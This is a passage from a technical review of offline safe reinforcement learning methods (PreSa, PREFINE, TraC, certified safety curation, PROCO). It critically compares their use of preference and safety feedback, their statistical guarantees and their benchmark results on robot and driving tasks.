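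Suppose the reference policy gives the actions in a safe segment a log-probability of −10 and those in an unsafe segment −2, and training raises these to −8 and −1. With β = 1, the safe segment scores 2 and the unsafe one 1. If the reference point is 1.5, PreSa classifies both correctly, but the trained policy still gives the unsafe actions about 1,100 times the probability of the safe ones. A reference policy cloned from mostly unsafe data is likely to start with such a gap.

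The other lemma bounds the difference between *F̂*, the average probability of correct classification on the *N* labelled segments, and *F*, the average on new segments from the same source. With probability at least 1 − τ,

$$|F - \hat F| \le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}.$$

The term ℜ<sub>N</sub> is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well policies of this type can fit random labels. Gong and colleagues don't calculate it, and it can be large for neural networks. The last term is just under 0.01 for 20,000 independent segments and a 5% chance that the bound fails. However, segments cut from the same trajectory are not independent.

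This bound doesn't support their conclusion that a policy that looks safe on the data will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed. *F* measures how well the policy separates safe from unsafe segments that other policies produced. After deployment, the policy's own actions affect which situations it encounters. The policy could swerve a car into a cycle lane that no recorded driver entered and crash, and the bound could still hold. A guarantee about deployment would have to limit how far the new policy departs from the logged behavior, as in the proof by Guo and colleagues described earlier.

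### PreSa on all 38 tasks

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on the whole of DSRL, with three budgets and three random seeds per task. For each task, PreSa learned from the synthetic feedback described earlier: 10,000 task preferences and 20,000 safety labels. The table gives normalised return followed by normalised cost, and counts a task as within budget if its average normalised cost is at most 1:

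| Method | Information used | SafetyGym | BulletGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | Task preferences, segment labels | 0.25, 1.23 | 0.41, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.51 | 31 |
| Adapted Safe RLHF | Task and safety preferences, segment labels | 0.32, 1.70 | 0.59, 1.49 | 0.37, 1.25 | 12 |
| Cloning safe segments | Segment labels | 0.38, 1.34 | 0.53, 2.11 | 0.10, 0.17 | 21 |
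| Cloning safe trajectories | True trajectory costs | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 | 31 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | True rewards and costs | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 | 21 |

PreSa is clearly safer than the adapted Safe RLHF, as it was in the human driving study. Its return is lower in every suite, but Safe RLHF's average cost is above the limit.

The adapted Safe RLHF fits reward and cost models and passes their outputs to Constrained Decision Transformer, so its results can be compared with those of the same algorithm given the true values. Learned values raised the average cost by 0.64 in SafetyGym and 0.45 in each of the other suites, and lowered return in all three. This supports the claim that model errors do harm, but it doesn't show that avoiding models solves the problem, since cloning safe segments also uses no cost model and had the highest average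 cost of all in BulletGym.

PreSa does less well than cloning safe trajectories. It had a lower return and a higher cost in SafetyGym, and a lower return at nearly the same cost in BulletGym. It was better on both measures only in MetaDrive. Cloning had access to exact trajectory costs, but it needs only a yes-or-no safety label for each trajectory. SafetyGym datasets average about 2,460 trajectories, so labeling them all would take less than a tenth of the 30,000 answers that PreSa uses, though a judge would have to watch a whole episode for each label.

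PreSa failed worst on two speed-limited robots, the hopper (cost 5.89) and the half-cheetah (cost 4.11). Cloning safe segments had costs of 0.64 and 0.54 on these tasks, with higher returns than PreSa. Both methods had the same safety labels, so the problem may lie in the preferences, which reward speed even though going too fast is unsafe in these tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because PreSa stayed well within the limit on the walker and the ant.

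Gong and colleagues also report a shorter table of 17 selected tasks, which is more favourable to PreSa. It omits the hopper and the half-cheetah, and gives PreSa's average cost in SafetyGym as 0.78 instead of 1.23. (The ten costs listed average 0.89.) In BulletGym, it leaves out a circling task with a cost of 3.78, which lowers PreSa's average from 0.81 to 0.29. Cloning safe trajectories has a cost of 0.86 on the selected BulletGym tasks, about three times PreSa's, but over all eight BulletGym tasks the two methods' costs are about the same.

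Averaging over the three budgets also hides some violations. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, PreSa's normalised cost was 0.72 on average, but 1.34 at the strictest budget of 10.

Combining safety and performance in a single binary label worked badly. This baseline labelled a segment good only if it was both safe and preferred, and trained a policy on those labels alone. The policy stayed within budget on 28 tasks, but its average returns in the three suites were 0.03, 0.23 and 0.00. A slow, safe segment can win its comparison if the other segment is slightly slower, so many segments labelled good performed the task poorly.

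### Choosing the threshold without a simulator

A designer can't set PreSa's threshold by converting a cost budget into δ, because δ measures classification accuracy. Raising it does reduce cost. In BulletGym, Gong and colleagues found:

| δ | Normalised return | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.51 | 2.54 |
| 0.65 | 0.47 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| 0.85 | 0.46 | 1.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

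Even a policy that had to classify segments correctly with probability 0.85 incurred well over the permitted cost. Only the highest threshold brought the average cost below 1.

The other settings matter just as much. Gong and colleagues varied α, β and the balance between safe and unsafe segments one at a time, and none of the nine alternatives kept the average BulletGym cost below 1. For instance, changing α from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the average from 0.81 to 1.26, mostly because the cost on one drone task rose from 0.33 to 2.49. Removing the reference point raised the average to 1.93. Without a simulator, a designer would have to choose all these settings without measuring the true cost of each finished policy.

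### PREFINE

Sometimes a skilled but unsafe policy already exists, and the designer only wants to make it safer. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes such a policy with 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains language models on pairs of responses without a reward model. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL, in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state.

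That condition causes a problem in control tasks. Two responses to the same prompt are easy to collect, but a log rarely contains two actions in exactly the same state. PREFINE fills the gap with the policy being trained. For each step of a safe trajectory, it samples an alternative action from the policy and treats the recorded action as the better one. For each step of an unsafe trajectory, it treats the sampled action as better. If *a*⁺ is the better action and *a*⁻ the worse, the loss uses the difference

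$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)},$$

and the full loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big[\log\operatorname{sig}(\beta\Delta) + \lambda\log\pi(a^+\mid s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\log\operatorname{sig}(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

The term with λ is behaviour cloning on the safe trajectories. Here λ is a fixed weight, not a Lagrange multiplier, and the budget only determines which trajectories count as safe.

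Many of the constructed pairs must be wrong, because a sampled action may be as safe as the recorded one and most steps in an unsafe trajectory are harmless. Verma and colleagues found that the share of comparisons affected by contradictory safety labels fell during training from about 70% to 62% on the half-cheetah and from 54% to 38% on the walker. Taking alternative actions from similar states in the log, where possible, gave even higher rates of contradiction. Verma and colleagues argue that sampled actions become more informative as the policy improves, because these actions are the mistakes it would make. But a safer policy also makes fewer mistakes, so its actions become worse examples of what to avoid.

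The cloning term limits the damage. Without it, cost fell further but return dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps.

Verma and colleagues tested PREFINE on 12 DSRL tasks, starting from a policy cloned from high-return trajectories regardless of cost. These are the averages over all 12:

| Method | Normalised return | Normalised cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 |
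| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |
| Preferences without the cloning term | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
| SafeDICE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Cloning the 100 safe trajectories | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |

PREFINE greatly reduces cost, and fine-tuning took about 1.5 hours on the walker task, compared with over ten for SafeDICE. There is less support for the claim that it keeps the original policy's performance. Return stayed at 0.93 on the ant task but fell from 0.95 to 0.41 on a ball-running task, and by about a quarter on average. Some loss may be unavoidable because part of the original return came from speeding.

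The cloning baseline is surprisingly weak. Its costs on the five speed-limited robots ranged from 3.21 to 5.22, while cloning all the safe trajectories gave costs between 0.04 and 1.07 in Gong and colleagues' results. The difference is possibly because Verma and colleagues chose safe trajectories with high returns. These trajectories probably run close to the speed limit, so a small copying error is enough to exceed it.

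PREFINE did much better than PreSa on the hopper and the half-cheetah, with costs of 0.33 and 0.15, but the two methods had different information. Verma and colleagues used the true return and cost of whole trajectories to pick the examples, so their 120 trajectories were sorted by safety and skill. PreSa learned from 64-step segments in its BulletGym tests, and its preferences and labels came from randomly drawn pairs.

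## Selecting whole trajectories and certifying the selection

A designer can also use feedback to choose which trajectories a policy imitates. The simplest method, the filter described earlier, drops every over-budget trajectory from the log and clones the rest. On DSRL, it stayed within budget on as many tasks as PreSa did.

However, someone has to label every trajectory. Cloning also treats all trajectories within budget alike. With a budget of 25, it copies drive B (return 7, cost 24) as closely as drive D (return 2, cost 0), although B leaves almost no room for copying errors and D barely does the task. And it does not use the over-budget trajectories, which show what to avoid.

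### Trajectory classification

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024) introduced TraC in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*. The method learns from both good and bad trajectories, which it first sorts into a desirable and an undesirable set. In the tests, the desirable set contained the half of the safe trajectories with the highest returns (the top quarter in MetaDrive). The undesirable set contained every unsafe trajectory and, in SafetyGym, the other half of the safe ones. For example, drive A would be undesirable because of its cost, and drive D because of its low return.

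TraC then trains the policy as a classifier. Each trajectory gets a score ψ, which rises as training makes the recorded actions more likely than they were under a policy cloned from the whole log. PreSa later used the same kind of score for segments. The predicted probability that the trajectory is desirable is sig(ψ). Before weighting, the loss is −log sig(ψ) for a desirable trajectory and −log(1 − sig(ψ)) for an undesirable one. The weights favour desirable trajectories with higher returns but treat all unsafe trajectories equally.

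PreSa corrects its worst mistakes only weakly. TraC's logarithm avoids this problem, so an undesirable trajectory with a score of 4 still gets 98% of the maximum correction.

Gong and colleagues tested TraC on all of DSRL with three budgets per task. The table gives normalised return and cost:

| Suite | Cloning safe trajectories | TraC |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.92 |
| BulletGym | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.61, 0.55 |
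| MetaDrive | 0.18, 0.58 | 0.53, 0.55 |
| Tasks within budget | 31 of 38 | 34 of 38 |

TraC nearly tripled the return in MetaDrive at about the same cost. Its four failures were all in SafetyGym. Plain cloning was much safer on two of them, with a cost of 1.07 on the swimmer, compared with 3.21 for TraC, and 0.54 on the half-cheetah, compared with 2.50. High-return trajectories on these speed-limited tasks may run close to the limit, so favouring them leaves less room for error.

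The undesirable trajectories are useful only alongside good ones. When Gong and colleagues trained on the undesirable set alone, returns were very low and costs were sometimes very high, because a policy trained only to avoid recorded behaviour does not learn what to do instead. Removing the initial clone also hurt performance, lowering the average BulletGym return from 0.61 to 0.12 and raising the cost from 0.52 to 2.71.

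TraC doesn't reduce the labelling work, since it needs each trajectory's return as well as a safety label. When Seo and colleagues gave it labels guessed from a few demonstrations, its returns were about half as high.

### Scoring trajectories from comparisons

Certified safety curation, the method of Haroon and Fleming, needs far fewer labels. For each task it uses 1,000 safety preferences between 30-step segments and 200 yes-or-no labels on whole trajectories. It has four stages:

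1. Learn a safety value for every state from the preferences.
2. Score each trajectory by the average value of its states.
3. Use the 200 labels to test how far down the ranking the selection can safely extend.
4. Clone the selected trajectories.

The first stage fits the Bradley-Terry model, with the sum of the state values as a segment's score. The value V(s) depends only on the state and is higher for safer states. A trajectory of *T* steps then scores

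$$g(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V(s_t).$$

Safety preferences can't fix the zero point of a learned cost, but this doesn't affect how trajectories are ranked, because adding a constant to every state's value changes every trajectory's score by the same amount. The safety labels then determine where to cut the ranking.

Averaging also makes the scores more reliable. The comparisons leave single-state values uncertain, because a segment's total can be right even if training overestimates one of its states and underestimates another. The 1,000 pairs also cover only 1.4% to 4.2% of the states in each log. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the training, the top-ranked 1% of steps overlapped by as little as 39%. By contrast, the learned values put 80% to 100% of new segment pairs in the right order.

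Those pairs were fairly easy to compare, however, because Haroon and Fleming drew segments from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the trajectories and skipped ties. Randomly chosen pairs would include more ties and near-ties. To choose pairs as they did, a designer would need to know each trajectory's rough cost, so in practice the method would require more safety information than its 1,200 answers.

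### Testing the selection with 200 labels

The 200 labelled trajectories are a random sample of the log, so about 30 of them should fall in the top 15% of the ranking, where the procedure starts. Haroon and Fleming want at most 25% of the selected trajectories to be unsafe, and they accept a 10% risk of error.

Suppose that exactly 25% of the top group is unsafe. The sample of 30 would then contain seven or eight unsafe trajectories on average, but it could contain fewer by luck. The binomial distribution gives the chance of seeing four or fewer:

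$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{30}{k}(0.25)^k(0.75)^{30-k} = 0.098.$$

For five or fewer, the chance is 0.203. The procedure therefore certifies the group only if at most four of the 30 are unsafe, or 13% of the sample. The gap between 13% and 25% allows for luck. (The real test uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for sampling from a finite log without replacement.)

If the top 15% passes, the procedure tests the top 20%, because a larger selection gives the clone more data. The top 20% should contain about 40 labels, and it passes if at most six are unsafe. The procedure continues in steps of five percentage points until a group fails or the top 70% has been tested, and then selects the last group that passed.

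Testing several groups with the same labels would normally raise the risk of error, but the fixed order prevents this. To certify a group that is too unsafe, the procedure must at some point pass the first such group in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The approach comes from *Learn then Test* (2021), which describes a general way to choose settings for a predictive algorithm with a statistical guarantee. For certified curation, the guarantee is

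$$P(\text{certified and more than 25\% unsafe}) \le 0.10,$$

where the probability is over the random choice of trajectories to label. It holds however poor the scores are, because bad scores only make the groups less likely to pass.

It is easy to misread this as a 90% chance that any given certificate is correct. The 10% limit applies to all runs of the procedure, including those that end without a certificate. Haroon and Fleming drew 2,000 fresh sets of labels for each of three trained scorers and checked the results against the true costs:

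| Task | Runs that gave a certificate | Certificates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier goal task | 65% | 7% |
| Walker | 49% | under 1% |
| Car robot, easier goal task | 33% | 13% |
| Half-cheetah | 24% | 20% |
| Point robot, harder goal task | 5% | 100% |

On the harder goal task, the top group is always too unsafe, so any certificate is wrong and comes from a lucky sample, yet the overall error rate is only 5%. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend also reporting an estimate of how often the procedure would certify on the same log. Dividing 10% by this rate gives an upper limit on the chance that a certificate is wrong, about 42% for the half-cheetah. Their estimates of the rate were reliable only for tasks where the procedure certified fairly often.

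### When the procedure refuses

If the top 15% fails its test, the procedure issues no certificate but still produces a policy. It uses the labels to estimate cautiously what share of the log is safe, then clones that share from the top of the ranking.

Every certificate requires passing the first test, so the chance of getting one depends on how unsafe the top 15% is and how many labels are available. With 30 labels in that group, the group passes about 71% of the time if 12% of it is unsafe, but less than 1% of the time if 35% is unsafe.

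More labels help only in the first case, because they make the estimate more precise, and a more precise estimate of 35% is still above 25%. Haroon and Fleming calculated how many labels each task would need for an even chance of a certificate:

| Task | Unsafe share of the top group | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier goal task | 12% | 140 |
| Walker | 14% | 203 |
| Car robot, easier goal task | 17% | 318 |
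| Half-cheetah | 19% | 501 |
| Car robot, harder goal task | 21% | 1,064 |
| Swimmer | 24% | over 3,200 |

Sometimes a log contains too few safe trajectories for the selection to be certified. Only about 11% of the hopper's trajectories are within budget, so even with a perfect ranking, the top 15 of every 100 would include 11 safe and four unsafe trajectories, making the selection 27% unsafe. Collecting more safe trajectories or accepting a higher unsafe share would help, but labelling more of the same log would not.

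On the swimmer, the problem seems to be the ranking. The top 15% is about 24% unsafe, but the larger selection the procedure fell back on was only 14.5% unsafe. Haroon and Fleming acknowledge that the scores are unreliable at the very top. Because the top group has to pass first, the procedure can fail to certify a selection even when a larger group would qualify.

### Steps, segments or whole trajectories

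Selecting whole trajectories is wasteful if only a few steps were dangerous. The usual alternative is to clone everything but give more weight to safer steps. Haroon and Fleming tested this on nine tasks, with weights based on either their learned values or the true costs. They raised a step's weight exponentially with how much it improved the value. The budgets were 20 for the speed-limited robots and 25 for the goal tasks:

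| Method | Tasks within budget | Half-cheetah cost | Ant cost | Point robot, easier goal task: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step weights, true cost of each step | 2 of 9 | 235 | 169 | 35 |
| Step weights, true future cost | 1 of 9 | 297 | 251 | 33 |
| Step weights, learned value | 7 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Whole-trajectory selection | 8 of 9 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Surprisingly, the true costs did much worse than values learned from comparisons. Part of the reason may be that the true cost of a step is zero until the moment of harm, while the learned value falls as a violation approaches. On the goal task, the learned value was lower near hazards, even though the model never received their positions as labels. This relationship mostly disappeared when Haroon and Fleming set the robot's speed to zero in the same states, so the value seems to reflect movement as well as distance. The lack of advance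 warning can't be the whole explanation, though, because true future cost includes later harm and did no better.

Haroon and Fleming argue that safety depends on sequences of actions, and that weighting each step separately breaks those sequences up. They prove this for a corridor where a robot chooses between a safe and a risky action at every step. Suppose one recorded trajectory in five comes from an expert who always acts safely, and the rest come from a policy that acts safely 70% of the time. Then 76% of the actions at each step are safe. A policy cloned from this data learns that percentage for each step separately, so its chance of taking ten safe actions in a row is 0.76¹⁰, or 6%.

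Giving safe actions 20 times as much weight as risky ones raises the chance of a safe action to 98.4% per step. The chance of a fully safe run is then 85% over ten steps, 21% over 100, and less than one in a million over 1,000. Cloning only the trajectories with no risky action produces a policy that is always safe, but deleting every risky step would work equally well in this corridor. The proof therefore shows that limited weights aren't enough, but not that whole trajectories are always the right unit to select.

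The experiments also favor trajectory selection less clearly than the true-cost results suggest. Step weights based on the learned value stayed within budget on only one task fewer than trajectory selection. Their main weakness was low return, which was 544 on the half-cheetah compared with 2,124 for trajectory selection, and 76 on the hopper compared with 998. On the easier goal task with the point robot, step weights stayed within budget and had a higher return than trajectory selection, 13.7 compared with 7.2.

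The evidence against filtering by segment is stronger. Cloning every safe segment kept only two of 15 tasks within budget, compared with 12 for cloning every safe trajectory. On one circling task with a budget of 25, the policy cloned from safe segments had a cost of 180, compared with 156 for cloning the entire log and 5 for cloning safe trajectories. This may be because the safe segments included the approach to the edge of the permitted area.

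A segment filter could partly correct for this by looking ahead. *Offline RLAIF* (2025) keeps a segment only if the next one also passes, on the assumption that earlier mistakes probably caused a later failure. The paper uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to assess whether segments succeed at the task, so the rule's effect on safety is untested.

In MetaDrive, TraC trained on pieces a quarter as long as the full trajectory and stayed within budget on all nine tasks. Each piece kept the label of the trajectory it came from, so a harmless-looking piece leading up to a crash still counted as undesirable. This suggests that the length of what is labelled matters more than the length of the pieces used for training.

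### Results on 15 tasks

Haroon and Fleming's main comparison covered five speed-limited robots and ten navigation tasks. They trained certified curation and the other cloning methods five times per task, except for the clone of the full log, which they trained once:

| Method | Safety information | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | None | 2 of 15 |
| Certified curation | 1,000 preferences and 200 trajectory labels | 12 of 15 |
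| Cloning safe trajectories | A label for every trajectory | 12 of 15 |
| Cloning safe segments | A label for every segment | 2 of 15 |
| Contrastive preference learning | The same 1,000 preferences | 4 of 15 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | The cost of every step | 5 of 15 |
| CPQ | The cost of every step | 4 of 15 |
| COptiDICE | The cost of every step | 2 of 15 |

Certified curation matched the filter that used a label for every trajectory, and both failed on the same three tasks. The methods that optimise a policy directly stayed within budget on two to five tasks, although three of them used the true cost of every step. Choosing the best cost target for each task raised Constrained Decision Transformer's total to seven tasks.

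Only four of the 12 successes came with a certificate: the half-cheetah, the walker and the easier goal tasks for the two robots. The other eight policies came from the uncertified fallback. One reason so few were certified is that the test counts every over-budget trajectory against the selection, while a policy only has to meet the budget on average.

The gain in safety often came with a much lower return. On the easier goal task with the point robot, cloning all trajectories gave a return of 17.5, cloning only the safe ones gave 10.4, and certified curation gave 7.2. On one button-pressing task, certified curation's return was slightly below zero. On the four certified tasks, the method also used recorded returns to keep only the half of the selected trajectories with the higher returns. Doing the same on the hopper without a certificate raised the cost to 82.

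These losses could mean that the method simply picks slow trajectories. Haroon and Fleming tested this by selecting as many of the lowest-return trajectories as there were safe trajectories in the log. The resulting policies stayed within budget on eight of 15 tasks, compared with one for a random selection. Choosing slow trajectories therefore explains some of the safety on this benchmark, but it failed badly on four of the five speed-limited robots, where the learned scores did much better.

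Certified curation, with its settings unchanged, also met a budget of 10 on five BulletGym tasks. On one of them, where a drone has to fly forward, the return fell from 383 to 42. The procedure cannot detect when a selection has become useless for the task.

Haroon and Fleming compared certified curation with the segment filter from the PreSa experiments and with contrastive preference learning, which supplies part of PreSa's objective, but not with PreSa itself or TraC. On the hopper and the half-cheetah, certified curation had normalised costs of 0.17 and 0.13, while Gong and colleagues reported 5.89 and 4.11 for PreSa. The gap is large, but PreSa learned from different feedback and its figures are averages over three budgets. A direct test would have to give both methods the same log, budget and number of answers.

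### Giving the selection to a stronger learner

A certificate describes a set of trajectories, so a designer can use the same set to train other methods. Haroon and Fleming gave certified selections to Constrained Decision Transformer, which predicts actions that should lead to a chosen return and cost. When trained on the full log, it exceeded the budget on all eight goal and button tasks, even when they set the target cost to a fifth of the budget. On one button task with a budget of 25, its cost stayed near 100 whatever target they chose.

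They trained it on three selections for each of the four certified tasks, with three runs per selection. All 36 policies were within budget, even though three of the 12 selections were slightly or moderately above the 25% limit.

Half of these runs are weak evidence, because Constrained Decision Transformer was already safe on the half-cheetah and the walker when it used the full log. The real improvement was on the two goal tasks, where the procedure's selections made it safe, cutting costs from about 37 to 7 for the car robot and 5 for the point robot. Returns also fell, from 26.1 to 7.5 for the car and from 20.2 to 5.2 for the point robot, so the method lost its usual advantage and did worse than simply cloning the same kind of selection.

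Constrained Decision Transformer was also more sensitive than cloning to the remaining unsafe trajectories. Haroon and Fleming relaxed the limit to 40% and tried 24 selections across eight tasks. Cloning stayed within budget on 22 and Constrained Decision Transformer on 14. They attribute this to cloning averaging over its data, which lets the safe majority outweigh the rest. A method designed to achieve high returns favours the unsafe trajectories, because those often have the highest returns.

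### Safe data can produce an unsafe policy

A cloned policy can be much less safe than the trajectories it was trained on. For the swimmer, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, below the 25% limit, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Its cost also varied widely between training runs. Cloning only the truly safe trajectories still exceeded the budget, with a cost of 36.8.

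A larger selection from the same ranking did better, with a cost of 14.6. The smaller selection may have left too little data for accurate cloning. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar trade-off in ordinary offline learning, where keeping only the top 10% of trajectories by return made results more variable than keeping them all and weighting the better ones more heavily.

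Haroon and Fleming give a bound that separates the quality of the data from errors in copying it. If a policy's action probabilities differ from those in the selected data by ε on average, its expected cost can exceed the data's by as much as

$$2T^2 c_{\max}\,\varepsilon,$$

where *T* is the number of steps and *c*<sub>max</sub> is the highest cost of a step. For 1,000 steps that can each cost 1, an ε of just 0.0001 allows an extra cost of 200. The bound is too loose to guarantee safety, and the certificate doesn't limit ε at all.

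The certificate doesn't limit the average cost of the data either, because it relies on yes-or-no labels, which don't measure how bad an unsafe trajectory is. Haroon and Fleming also tried to certify the average cost directly. With 200 trajectories, this worked on only one task, in 5% to 8% of attempts.

A guarantee about a policy required running it, so the researchers ran each of the 75 trained policies for 2,000 new episodes and calculated an upper bound on its expected cost. On ten of the 15 tasks, the bound was within budget for all five training runs. This kind of test gives the designer the most important information, but it requires an accurate simulator or live use.

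On one circling task with a budget of 25, three of the five policies had costs between 4.7 and 7.3, and the other two had costs of 27.6 and 59.1. Across all the tasks, the size and purity of a selection each explained only about a tenth of the differences in cost between training runs, so a designer could not have identified the two unsafe policies from their training data.

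## Amounts, proportions and errors in the feedback

One method may produce safer policies than another because of its algorithm or because of the feedback it received. Some experiments isolate the effect of the feedback by changing it while keeping the method fixed. Most of them use PreSa, which trains a policy directly on task preferences and safety labels, or certified curation, which selects whole trajectories to clone. A few use OSIL, which infers costs from non-preferred demonstrations, or DexDICE, which combines safe demonstrations with high-performing ones.

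### Comparisons won by unsafe behaviour

If a judge compares two segments on task performance alone, an unsafe segment often wins. A designer might want to discard such comparisons, since they seem to teach the policy to prefer dangerous behaviour. Gong and colleagues tried this with PreSa on the eight BulletGym tasks. They dropped every pair whose preferred segment was unsafe, including pairs in which both segments were unsafe. The table gives normalised return and cost:

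| Task | All pairs | Filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, running | 0.19, 0.09 | −0.08, 5.46 |
| Car, running | 0.96, 0.00 | 0.44, 0.00 |
| Drone, running | 0.16, 0.33 | 0.02, 0.00 |
| Ant, running | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.35, 0.46 |
| Ball, circling | 0.22, 0.03 | 0.00, 5.03 |
| Car, circling | 0.08, 0.91 | −0.10, 3.23 |
| Drone, circling | 0.54, 0.72 | −0.26, 0.03 |
| Ant, circling | 0.55, 3.78 | 0.00, 0.00 |
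| Average | 0.41, 0.81 | 0.05, 1.77 |

Return fell on every task, while safety cost rose on three tasks and fell on four. Most of the filtered policies barely did the task, and some of them also exceeded the safety limit.

Gong and colleagues conclude that reward information matters even for unsafe trajectories. A shortage of pairs after filtering can't explain the lost return, because PreSa had an average return of 0.42 when it learned from just 100 unfiltered pairs, and the filter should leave more than that. On the ball-running task with a budget of 10, only about 20% of segments are safe. If the pairs are random, both segments are safe in about 4% of them, so at least 400 of the 10,000 pairs should survive the filter. The same estimate for the ball-circling task is about 285. A shortage of pairs could explain some of the extra cost, because the policies trained on 100 pairs had an average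 cost of 2.01.

The filter also biases the comparisons that remain. Suppose the earlier example had a fifth drive, E, with a return of 1 and a cost of 50. A beats the other four drives on task performance, but the filter removes these four comparisons, so A disappears from the data. The only unsafe drive left is E, which loses all its remaining comparisons. A learner could then learn to associate unsafe driving with poor task performance, and avoid the useful parts of that driving along with the dangerous parts.

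This supports Gong and colleagues' reading, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Each pair also comes with two safety labels, and if the filter removed those too, it also removed many examples of unsafe behaviour. Dropping the preferences while keeping all the labels would separate the effect of losing preferences from that of losing labels. Bad examples aren't always useful, though. In Brown and colleagues' mixing experiment, deliberately bad demonstrations lowered return on three of four tasks.

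### Logs with few or no violations

Some logs contain almost no unsafe behaviour. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robot data collection in which someone stops the robot whenever it comes close to an obstacle. Every recorded state is safe, including the last one before each stop, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. The recorded costs are therefore all zero, and a method that learns from them treats that last state like any other.

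Their method, PROCO, makes up for the missing violations with a written description of the danger:

1. A large language model reads a description of the task, the state variables and the safety rule. It then writes a cost function that marks states as safe or unsafe, with instructions to be stricter than the rule.
2. PROCO tests this function on the data. The function should mark every known unsafe state as unsafe, and the share of the safe log that it marks as unsafe should fall within a chosen range. If it fails, the language model receives the results and tries again.
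3. PROCO trains several models to predict the next state and simulates short continuations from recorded states, adding noise to the policy's actions. It keeps the continuations that contain a violation.
4. Using the log and these simulated violations, PROCO estimates whether each state still allows an escape. An existing offline safe learning algorithm then uses the estimates to train the policy.

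For the simulated data, the estimate in the fourth step follows the rule

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s'}\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\},$$

where *h*(s) is positive for an unsafe state and zero or negative for a safe one, and γ is the discount factor. The minimum picks the best escape from the next state *s′*. The maximum over *s′* takes the worst prediction from the several models, so disagreement between them makes the estimate more cautious. The outer maximum keeps a later safe stretch from cancelling out a violation.

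A strict cost function also reduces the effect of prediction errors. Suppose a robot would hit a wall in six steps but come within half a metre of it in two. If the cost function marks everything within half a metre of the wall as unsafe, the models need to predict only two steps accurately. Xue and colleagues prove a bound in which the estimate for a doomed state becomes less reliable as the number of steps and the models' error increase.

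Xue and colleagues used logs that contained no violations, sometimes adding up to 100 unsafe transitions. On SafetyGymnasium tasks with safe-only logs, they report that combining PROCO with existing algorithms improved safety by over 400%. This is a large relative improvement, but it doesn't show whether the policies met the goal, a hard constraint of no violations.

PROCO therefore replaces unsafe examples with another source of information about safety, but it still needs the task reward. It suits dangers that someone can describe in terms of the recorded variables, such as distance from an obstacle. It is less suited to dangers that people can recognise but can't state as a rule. Without unsafe examples, the second step also can't detect a cost function that overlooks a danger, because a log of safe behaviour can show only where the function wrongly marks that behaviour as unsafe.

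### How much feedback is enough

Gong and colleagues trained PreSa on different numbers of pairs, each with one task preference and two safety labels. These are averages over the eight BulletGym tasks:

| Pairs | Normalised return | Normalised cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 2.01 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 1.09 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 7 |

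More feedback made the policies safer but left their return unchanged. Nearly all of the improvement came with the first 2,000 pairs, or 6,000 answers. On the drone-running task, the cost rose from 0.52 at 2,000 pairs to 1.24 at 5,000, then fell to 0.33 at 10,000, so the worse result at 5,000 is probably chance. Extra feedback didn't help on the ant-circling task, where the cost was 3.67 with 100 pairs and 3.78 with 10,000.

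Burnwal and colleagues varied the number of non-preferred trajectories given to OSIL from 5 to 50 on a single circling task. OSIL's performance declined gradually with fewer trajectories, but it stayed ahead of the other methods at every size. Shrinking the unlabelled pool from 673 trajectories to 100 had a similar effect. Burnwal and colleagues think this happens because a few trajectories can't cover every kind of unsafe behaviour, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid the rest. If so, five trajectories showing different mistakes could be more useful than fifty showing the same one.

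Seo and colleagues report that DexDICE's performance held up on DSRL with fewer demonstrations and with worse ones. With less safe data, however, the policy must give up more safe behaviour to keep the guarantee in their zero-violation theorem. For a 95% guarantee, the share of safe steps that the method must reject rises from about 1.4% with ten safe episodes of 1,000 steps each to about 4.3% with one, even if the steps are independent.

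Certified curation can also work with fewer comparisons. With only 100 pairs, the proportion of selected trajectories that were safe fell most on the hopper, by 12 percentage points, and several tasks showed no measurable loss. Haroon and Fleming describe this as halving the number of pairs, but their main experiments used 1,000.

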